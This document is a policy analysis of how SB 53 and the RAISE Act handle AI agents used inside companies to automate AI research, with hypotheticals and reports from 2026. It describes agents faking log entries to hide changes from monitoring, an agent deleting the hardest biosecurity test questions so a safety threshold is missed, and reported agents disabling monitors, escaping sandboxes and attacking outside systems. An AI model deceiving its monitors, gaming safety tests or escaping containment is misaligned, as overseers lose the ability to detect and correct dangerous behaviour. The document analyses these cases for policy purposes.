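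Suppose that on 9 February an agent speeding up slow code removes a check that records every change to the training data. The agent describes the removal in its notes, and an engineer finds it the next day. The agent has not deceived anyone, so no incident report is due. If the agent instead left the check in place and fed it invented entries to hide its own changes from staff, that would be deception to subvert monitoring. If this also demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk, and the engineer recognised both the deception and the increased risk on 10 February, the report would be due in New York on 13 February and in California on 25 February.

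The company could reasonably argue that a single faked log in a research system does not make a catastrophe materially more likely. The argument would be weaker if the hidden changes affected data used to train the next model to refuse requests for help with weapons.

The company uses 200 questions to test whether its next model will help someone make a biological weapon. In its framework, it promises to add safeguards if the model gives dangerous answers to more than 5 percent of the questions. An agent assigned to make the test run faster deletes the 40 slowest questions, which are also the hardest. The model would have given dangerous answers to 30 of those 40, and it gives them to 2 of the other 160. The full test would have shown a rate of 16 percent (32 out of 200), but the shortened test shows 1.25 percent (2 out of 160), so the company adds no safeguards.

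If the company releases the model in April, it will summarise the wrong result in its transparency report. If it reasonably believed the result, SB 53's good-faith exception protects that statement. But the exception does not cover the duty to comply with the framework, so the company may have broken its promise about safeguards without knowing it. Until somebody notices the missing questions, the company will also have no assessment of the event to summarise. Maheshwari and colleagues want developers to report tampering with test infrastructure as evidence about a model's inclinations, but neither Act requires this when the tampering is not deceptive.

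At 1.5 times the earlier speed of AI research, a quarter brings as much progress as four and a half months did before, and a year brings as much as 18 months did. The Acts' schedule does not adjust, so each yearly review of the framework has to cover 50% more change.

Agents that run on the small model, trained with 4×10^25 operations, fall outside the duties to submit summaries and report incidents, even when they do the same jobs as the other agents. If one of them had faked the log entries, the company would not have had to report it. The company may have chosen the small model for a job only to save money, but the choice also determines whether it must report an incident to the state.

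A company could go through this quarter and comply with both Acts without sending anything to either state. If its safety team writes up the logging check, the summary due in New York by 30 April might be a single page and need not mention the other four events.

### Measures that neither Act requires

Most analyses since 2025 find that the Acts affect research agents only indirectly. IFP concludes that the state laws require frameworks covering internally deployed models but no disclosures specific to automated research. It adds that SB 53's whistleblower protections could help if an employee reasonably believes the research creates a catastrophic danger. Charnock and colleagues find that SB 53 does not specify what a developer must disclose about internal deployments. Pistillo, writing in 2025 about European law, cites SB 53 as a statute that expressly covers internal use and contrasts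 such laws with the EU's code, which refers only indirectly to internal deployment for research.

Maheshwari and colleagues go furthest in connecting the two subjects, calling the use of models for automated research "a critical focus for risk reporting" and including it in their recommended template for reports under both Acts. California's officials seem to agree that the present law falls short. The Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues lists self-improving AI among the novel challenges the state still has to address, and *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) presents transparency about automated research as one of several proposed additions to the law.

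Four kinds of information are missing, and researchers have proposed ways to measure each.

| Missing information | Proposed measures | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Share of research that agents do | Fraction of the company's real engineering tasks that a model can solve; computing power spent on experiments that AI designed, compared with those that people designed | Deciding how to count and weight tasks, and how much human help is too much |
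| Computing power that agents use | Share of the computing spent on running models inside the company that goes to privileged research and engineering work, averaged over a month | Revealing the company's strategy |
| Rate of progress that agents cause | Yearly fall in the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance | Separating the agents' contribution from other causes |
| Level of human review | Share of changes to the training system that a human expert reviews; how long agents run without human steering | Telling a careful review from a quick approval |

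The measures for the share of research and the rate of progress come from Maheshwari and colleagues, and those for computing power and human review from Charnock and colleagues. Maheshwari and colleagues also suggest comparing what a company spends on running models for research with what it pays its human researchers. This ratio would be simple to calculate, but it would change with the price of computing even if agents did the same work.

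The numbers also depend on how companies label their work. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, a commentary on the November 2026 proposals, Wiblin warns that a reporting rule must define AI research so that companies can't avoid the rule by relabeling. An agent that makes a chatbot answer faster is improving a product, but the same improvement also speeds up every agent that does research. A company could honestly classify that work as either product development or AI research.

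A legislature could also name research automation as a reason to report, without using numbers. IFP describes one such bill, the federal AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026. It would require reports on an internal model that "has demonstrated the ability to materially accelerate or automate" AI research and development, but only if the model does so "unprompted". Research agents normally work on tasks that their developers assign, so a company could argue that its agents had never shown the ability without a prompt. The bill might therefore miss thousands of agents that are improving AI systems.

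### Warning sign or trade information

One argument for requiring these measures, made by IFP, is that automated research could speed up progress quickly and with little warning, so governments need information before it happens. Maheshwari and colleagues describe the extent of research automation as a leading indicator of accelerating capabilities. They also expect companies to become more reluctant to sell models that speed up research, since selling them would help competitors. Tests of the models on sale, which are the usual indicators, may then reveal less and less about the models companies use internally.

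According to IFP, Anthropic's models achieved a 97 percent improvement in one project on an open problem in AI safety, while two human researchers achieved 23 percent in a similar amount of time, five to seven days. METR projects in a simple forecast that more than 99 percent of AI research tasks will be automated by 2032. Charnock and colleagues write that outsiders can tell how large an accident could become if they know how long agents run without steering and how many of their changes people review.

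The case against disclosure is that any business would regard most of this information as private. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that figures on computing power could reveal how a company divides its resources, or that it has begun training a new model long before release. Disclosing a sharp shift towards internal use could also push competitors to automate faster, which is the opposite of what a safety law should achieve. Companies may fear that admitting to little human review will draw scrutiny from regulators.

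A deeper objection is that the Acts exist to prevent mass death and destruction, and a company that does research 1.5 times faster has only become more productive. IFP accepts that even full automation might only continue the present trend, for example because companies run short of useful data or because gains in fields where results are easy to check, such as mathematics, do not carry over to messier work. It would like companies to publish the figures and thinks the public interest outweighs commercial sensitivity, but it opposes a legal mandate for most of these figures. It would limit mandates to how companies manage risk, report incidents, protect whistleblowers and specify their models' behaviour.

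The objection about secrecy is weaker than it looks. Companies already publish the figures that reflect well on them, including Anthropic's 26 percent and its fourfold gain in productivity, so it is no secret that such numbers exist. Under a mandate, a company gives up the choice of which numbers to release, how to define them and when to release them. The confidential channel to the state also answers most of the worry about competitors, and Charnock and colleagues suggest further protections, such as reporting proportions instead of absolute amounts and delaying publication.

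The objection about relevance is stronger, but it applies more to some measures than to others. The rate of progress is the hardest of the four to measure, and its link to any particular catastrophe is the most speculative. The share of research done by agents is informative only when reported with how closely people check their work. Computing power is easier to verify because companies meter it, but it is also the most commercially sensitive, so it fits better in a confidential filing than in a public one.

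The level of human review is different because it bears directly on the risks that the Acts already cover. In the hypothetical quarter, an official could have used it to judge whether anyone was likely to notice the missing safety questions before the company relied on the result. Disclosing it would also reveal little about strategy, since a competitor would have limited use for a statement that human experts review 15 percent of the changes agents make to the training system. Neither state can currently expect to receive such a statement.

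## Whether confidential self-reporting is enough

Both Acts let a developer assess its own internal use and report to the state in confidence. The Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues calls California's approach "trust but verify". The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence because they hold most of the technical expertise, and government bodies check their claims. Internal use gets little checking, because a state office that receives a summary of an assessment has no express power to see the assessment itself.

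Confidential self-reporting can therefore work only if developers assess themselves candidly, officials can understand and use what they receive, penalties and whistleblowers deter evasion, and secrecy protects security without much harm to the public. The events of 2026 provide some evidence on each condition.

### Candid self-assessment

A developer knows its models better than any official could, and it is often the first harmed when they misbehave, as OpenAI was when its agents took over one of its own research clusters. Companies have published findings that embarrass them. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents deployed inside the company had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. A month later it published research finding that models become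 harder to supervise as they become more capable. Internal-use summaries are meant to convey findings like these, and OpenAI published these even though neither Act required it to.

Critics reply that a company still chooses what to study and what to disclose. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, the company had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents but had told state investigators about more than 80, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

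This gap shows how much a company's account can grow when an investigator asks questions, which nobody does before a company writes an internal-use summary. It does not show that OpenAI lied. No law required the company to publish every incident, the state's allegations remain unproven, and 80 losses of control do not mean 80 successful attacks. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports that OpenAI says it has found no other incident as severe as the attack on Hugging Face.

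Honest ignorance may be a bigger problem than dishonesty. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that, in the weeks before the July attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped their testing environment. If the company's safety team had written a summary in June, it could have sincerely reported that the controls were working. The state can reasonably assume that a company will be candid about dangers it has found, but candour won't reveal dangers the company hasn't looked for.

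### What officials can do with a summary

Both states are adding staff. In California, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced plans in 2025 to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). Michael Chen, who co-wrote the Carnegie report, now works at Cal OES. But another of the report's writers has joined Anthropic and one of its advisers OpenAI, so the state is competing for staff with the companies it oversees.

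Officials who read these summaries need expertise because a true summary can still mislead. According to IBTimes UK, the state alleges that on 20 September an agent escaped its sandbox during an OpenAI training run and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before people intervened. Suppose a company with a similar record wrote in its summary that its monitoring "detects sandbox escapes within minutes". An untrained official might take that as good news, while a trained one would ask how long the agent kept running after it was detected.

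The trained official would still have no express right to an answer. The Attorney General has more power, but his experience is not encouraging. In late September his office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In November the state complained that it had received "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages (The Vanguard USA, *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, 2026). OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed the office several times. If the state is right, even a formal investigation could not get detailed answers, and Cal OES has much less power to demand them.

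Policymakers' limited expertise can also be a reason to require less of AI companies. Policy analyst Dean Ball, the Carnegie adviser who later joined OpenAI, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* that the public relies mainly on "faith in the frontier labs" as companies automate AI research. He nevertheless opposed imposing standards at that time because he doubted that policymakers could design good ones. Carnegie's writers describe a similar dilemma, since acting early can entrench ineffective rules and acting late can leave society exposed. They present SB 53 as a way to resolve it because the law generates evidence for later policy.

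That is a good argument for collecting information, but it holds only if the information arrives and someone uses it. The Acts don't set minimum content for summaries of internal use or require the office to review them, so the summaries may provide little evidence for later decisions.

### False statements and the good-faith defence

The state can't easily check a summary, so much depends on whether a company would risk misleading the state. SB 53, in AGORA's copy, forbids every frontier developer to make "a materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. A large frontier developer also must not mislead anyone about whether it is following its own framework. The ban covers the confidential summaries because it isn't limited to published statements. New York has the same ban.

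Neither Act defines "materially". In law, a falsehood is usually material if it could matter to a reasonable person's judgment. If a company reported 1,010 trials when it ran 1,000, the report would be false but not materially false. If it reported that its monitors caught 38 of 40 escape attempts when they caught 28, the falsehood would be material, because the monitors missed 12 attempts rather than 2.

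The Acts excuse a false statement only if the company made it in good faith and had reasonable grounds for it. For example, a company that told Cal OES that no agent disabled its monitoring during the quarter, although one did, would have to meet both conditions to be excused.

| What lay behind the statement | Good faith | Reasonable | Does the defence apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The security lead knew of the case and left it out | No | No | No |
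| Nobody had checked the logs | Possibly | Doubtful | Probably not |
| Staff searched the logs carefully and missed the case | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The defence is fair to companies that make honest mistakes, and the requirement of reasonableness stops a company from making confident claims about things it never checked. But a company can avoid that requirement by saying nothing about a subject, because an omission is misleading only if it distorts what the summary does contain. A company that had not checked its logs could safely leave them out, and the official reading the summary might not notice.

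SB 53's ban on false statements covers every frontier developer, but its penalty clause applies only to large ones.

### What missing four summaries would cost

Suppose a large developer assesses the risk from its internal agents every quarter but sends neither state a summary for a year. If each missed summary counts as one violation, the maximum penalty is $4 million in California and $10 million in New York, where the limit is $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. A company must have more than $500 million in revenue to count as large, and the penalties would be 0.8 percent and 2 percent of that amount. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, they would be 0.02 percent and 0.05 percent.

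The actual penalties would probably be lower. California's penalties depend on the severity of the violation, and a court might treat a late document as less serious than a disaster. In New York, a company could argue that the higher limit applies only after a court has found a first violation, which would reduce its maximum to $4 million as well.

If a company puts the chance that the state finds out at one in ten, the expected fine for withholding four summaries is at most $400,000 in California and $1 million in New York. A chief executive who feared losing a few months' lead to a competitor might accept that. Bad publicity and a lawsuit could cost far more than the fine, but a violation must become known before it can damage the company's reputation.

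A company would spend less by making no assessments than by making them and withholding the summaries. It would then have no summaries to send, so no penalty for failing to send them, however large, would deter it.

In both states, only the Attorney General can seek these penalties. Cal OES receives the summaries but can't fine a company that fails to send one, and competitors and victims of an attack can't seek penalties either. This protects companies from a large number of private lawsuits over paperwork, but it makes enforcement depend on one elected official's budget and priorities. California also has a financial stake in the industry, although Attorney General Bonta has sued OpenAI. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic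 and OpenAI, which helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus.

### Who may speak up

Employees are the most likely to know that a company has left something out. SB 53 forbids a frontier developer to use a contract or policy to stop a *covered employee* from reporting certain concerns, or to retaliate against one who reports them. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk.

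Covered employees have strong protection. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. The court may award attorney's fees and may issue an injunction while the case continues. A large developer must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports a concern. It must share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter, except with any officer or director whom a report accuses.

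But the class is narrow. A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Suppose a company's summary omits a finding that its agents can switch off their monitors, and four people know about it:

- The safety researcher who wrote the assessment is a covered employee.
- An engineer on a product team saw the logs but has no responsibility for risk. California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects her if she reports a violation of SB 53, but the new chapter does not protect her if she reports a danger that breaks no rule.
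- A contractor who ran the tests is not an employee, so the chapter does not cover him.
- A researcher who left the company last month has no clear protection either.

A company may comply with SB 53 and still be running a dangerous system, so the danger can matter more than the violation. The four people might also want to report to different bodies. The chapter protects reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, and certain people inside the company, but not reports to Cal OES, the office that received the incomplete summary. A covered employee who told Cal OES that the summary broke the law could still rely on the general statute, but one who told it only about the danger could not rely on either the statute or the chapter.

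According to Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, the legislature narrowed the class of protected employees late in the process. A narrow class has advantages, since risk staff understand the evidence best and fewer people might give away trade secrets through a misunderstanding. But it assumes that risk staff will be the ones to notice a problem. The OpenAI team that noticed its agents reaching the internet in May 2026 may have had no responsibility for incident risk.

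Fear of a company's reaction can also stop people from reporting, even when the law protects them. California accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). A policy or contract that prevented covered employees from reporting to the Attorney General would violate SB 53.

From January 2027, California's Attorney General must publish a yearly anonymised report on what covered employees have told his office, so the public may learn more about internal use from whistleblowers than from developers' own summaries. New York did not copy SB 53's whistleblower chapter into the RAISE Act, so employees there depend on the state's general whistleblower law.

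### The enforcement record

No penalty under SB 53 has become public since the Act took effect in January 2026. Bonta's suit of 16 November against the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC is the largest action so far over dangers that arose inside a company. Its caption cites two much older laws, section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, which bans unfair competition, and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which deals with public nuisances. It does not cite SB 53. The ban on unfair competition covers "unlawful" business practices, so Bonta could base a claim under it on a violation of SB 53, but news accounts of the complaint describe no such claim.

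The choice makes sense because SB 53 provides only for civil penalties, while the older laws let the state ask for an order that OpenAI change how it tests models and do not require a link to catastrophic risk. A claim for a missed incident report would have had to overcome Cal OES's statement that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold". A claim that OpenAI broke its own framework would have been weakened by the loose wording of its promises. SB 53's ban on false statements would have been the most natural basis, since the state accuses OpenAI of assuring the public that it kept strict control over its tests, but OpenAI could have argued that it made the statements in good faith and that they were not about catastrophic risk.

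The state is seeking 2,500 dollars from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the total would be 400,000 dollars, less than half the maximum for one violation of SB 53. A court might instead count violations by, for example, the number of people misled. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, so the penalties may be a small part of what the company stands to lose.

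OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told NPR that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The objection to suing only one company is fair, since Anthropic's models also broke into outside systems in 2026. The Attorney General replies that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. No court has ruled on these claims.

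The case might reveal more about internal use than a year of summaries. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, told Myrow that a judge could order better monitoring of AI agents, and that discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence, could produce a fuller account of the incidents. Myrow notes that this depends on the case not settling before trial. Fifteen other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the attack.

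Two public complaints concern SB 53. One is the watchdog's claim about OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which the company disputes. In the other, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, argued that SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) may have broken the law by releasing Grok 4.5 without a transparency report, according to the Center for AI Safety's *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*. There are no reports that the Attorney General has acted on either complaint.

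Both complaints are about released models. An outside group can notice that a transparency report is missing, but not that a company has failed to send Cal OES a confidential document. Outside groups therefore cannot help the Attorney General enforce the duty on internal use, where their help would be needed most.

### What secrecy protects and what it costs

SB 53 keeps the summaries secret because, according to its last section, they may contain information that "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". That is a good reason to protect details such as how an agent disabled its monitors and the commands it used, which could help an attacker or a dishonest employee and could end up in the training data of later models. It is a weaker reason to withhold simpler facts, such as how many assessments a company made, which models they covered and whether the company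 changed anything as a result.

Secrecy also keeps information from other developers. Anthropic found its own three breaches after OpenAI publicly disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI had reported the attack only confidentially, Anthropic might not have known to look. Neither state has a duty to pass such warnings to other companies.

Companies could answer that public disclosure is now legally risky. Bonta drew on OpenAI's own disclosures to build his complaint, so any company's lawyers could reasonably advise it to publish less. This is a real drawback of the lawsuit, but confidential filing would not remove it, because nothing in SB 53 bars the Attorney General from using the summaries as evidence against the company. A company that fears a lawsuit therefore has the same reason to be vague in a confidential summary as in a blog post.

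The public also has a greater need to know when a company's account is disputed. According to the Associated Press, Bonta alleges in the complaint that nobody knows the full extent of OpenAI's violations or of the risk of future harm, because the company has not been transparent. This may be overstated, since OpenAI has published a detailed technical report and commissioned an independent one. But most developers have neither kind of report. Publishing the simpler facts while keeping the details secret would reduce companies' security only a little, and it would let outsiders see whether anyone was assessing internal use at all.

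### Independent verifiers

Someone outside the company could test its claims without making them public. California has two new laws that move in this direction, and in September 2026 Governor Newsom, who had recently signed them, ordered agencies to speed up their implementation. According to Random Length News, SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, creates a framework for independent verification organisations, which can assess AI models for safety and risk. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

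SB 813 and AB 1405 make verifiers available, but developers can still decide not to use one. In November, the governor's experts separately recommended that the state require independent testing. Until the legislature acts on that recommendation, the two laws mostly help developers that already want their work checked.

Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect in 2027, goes further by requiring yearly audits by an outside organisation. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, the audits test whether a company is following the safety framework it wrote for itself, but not whether that framework is good enough. An auditor would catch a company that promised to assess its internal agents every quarter and did so only once. But a company that promised to assess them only "where appropriate" would probably pass, even if it had assessed none all year.

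The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, would have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation license verifiers, whose work would include judging whether a company's safety measures were adequate to deal with catastrophic risk. The draft did not force companies to follow the verifiers' recommendations, though an aide to Trahan told Transformer that the final bill would. In return, Congress would override state laws on the "development" of AI models for three years while allowing state laws on "deployment". SB 53's rules on internal use could be overridden, since the draft does not count internal use as deployment. Transformer expected the bill to struggle because leaders of both parties were sceptical.

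Auditors also have reasons not to be fully candid. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories to keep working with them, CalMatters reports. This pressure may lead auditors to accept limits like those METR and Redwood accepted when they investigated the Hugging Face attack. An official who relies on an audit with such limits learns only what the company allowed the auditor to see.

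Verification also conflicts with secrecy to some extent. Each auditor who can see a company's logs and security measures could leak them or be hacked. Licensing can reduce this risk by requiring verifiers to meet security standards, but a developer with a very capable unreleased model would still have a legitimate reason to limit access.

### The November 2026 recommendations

Several of the experts' recommendations, which Newsom released on 18 November, address weaknesses in confidential self-reporting. The four authors are Jason Goldman, a former Google and Twitter executive; Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University; Alondra Nelson, who ran the White House science office under President Biden; and Rob Reich of Stanford.

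| Measure | Weakness it addresses | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Framework for verifiers (SB 813) and auditor registry (AB 1405) | Candour | Signed |
| Yearly audits in Illinois (SB 315) | Candour about compliance | Takes effect in 2027 |
| Licensed verifiers, perhaps assigned by the state | Candour, and auditors' dependence on companies | Proposed |
| State safety standards | Officials' ability to judge what they receive | Proposed |
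| Incident reports within 48 hours | Officials' ability to act in time | Proposed |
| Protection for contractors and former employees | Weak deterrence | Proposed |
| Emergency shutdown orders | Weak deterrence | Proposed |
| Disclosure of computing power used to automate AI development | Secrecy and missing information | Proposed |
| Limits on using AI to design AI | The limits of reporting as such | Proposed |

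*Licensed verifiers.* The state would license verification organisations and could revoke the licence of any that lost its independence or technical competence. The experts also suggest that the state consider choosing the verifier for each evaluation, instead of letting the company hire one. That would address Saurous's complaint more directly than a licence, because a verifier would no longer need to please a company to get its next contract. Testing would cover "all stages of model training, development, and deployment". A bill based on this proposal should name internal use explicitly, since neither "development" nor "deployment" clearly covers a finished model that only the company's own staff use.

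Requiring incident reports within 48 hours would shorten California's deadline from 15 days and make it a day shorter than New York's. The change would help only if California also widened its definition of a reportable incident, as the experts propose, because most of the 2026 incidents probably fell outside the current one. A very short deadline also takes staff away from dealing with the incident, so it suits a brief first notice better than a full account.

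Extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees would cover two of the four people in the earlier example. The proposal, as CalMatters describes it, would not help the product engineer who sees a danger that breaks no rule. Widening the definition of a covered employee to include anyone with reasonable cause for concern would protect that engineer, but it would also lead to more reports from people who misread what they saw.

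*Shutdown orders.* State officials could order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous AI system if its developer refused to contain it, and developers would have to show that they could shut their models down. The threat of a shutdown would deter a company much more than a $1 million fine. For internal models, however, this power depends on reporting, because officials can't order the shutdown of a model they don't know about, and an internal-use summary need not name any model.

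Neither Act requires developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. Requiring it would produce a figure that is harder to fudge than a judgment about risk. The figure would help officials decide which companies to question, even if officials kept it confidential.

A proposal to limit recursive self-improvement would go beyond reporting by letting the state cap the use of AI to build more capable AI. Random Length News describes recursive self-improvement as a scenario in which a model can design its successor "without human input". A cap based on that definition would miss most current work, because people still set the priorities and step in when agents fail. CalMatters describes the proposal more broadly, as limits on using AI to design AI, which could cover an engineer who asks a coding assistant to fix a training script. The legislature would have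 to decide how broad the limit should be, and officials would need reliable information about what happens inside companies to enforce it.

### Objections and the next bills

Industry has not rejected the recommendations outright. Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, who helped write the Carnegie report before joining the company, welcomed the progress on independent evaluation. Pusateri told the Associated Press that OpenAI wanted to work with the Attorney General on industry-wide safety standards. Neither endorsed shutdown orders or limits on research in these statements.

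Policy analysts have raised more detailed objections. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, support more government visibility into automated research but warn against creating a new regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused, for instance by concentrating power in a few companies. They also want to avoid rules that put more cautious laboratories at a disadvantage. Licensing could cause both problems. The cost of an audit would be a greater burden for a small developer than for OpenAI, and officials who could choose auditors and order shutdowns might use those powers against companies they disliked. Clear criteria for a shutdown and quick court review would reduce that danger but would also slow the state's response in an emergency.

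Others may find the proposals too narrow because they address only catastrophic risk and leave out harms such as discrimination, lost jobs and damage to children's mental health. The coauthors answer that a system of credentialed auditors would make it easier to test models for other harms later.

California legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law". Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and has won a seat in Congress, has pledged to introduce AI safety legislation there. Becerra's two priorities would help the state respond after something has gone wrong, but neither would require a company to assess its internal use beforehand.
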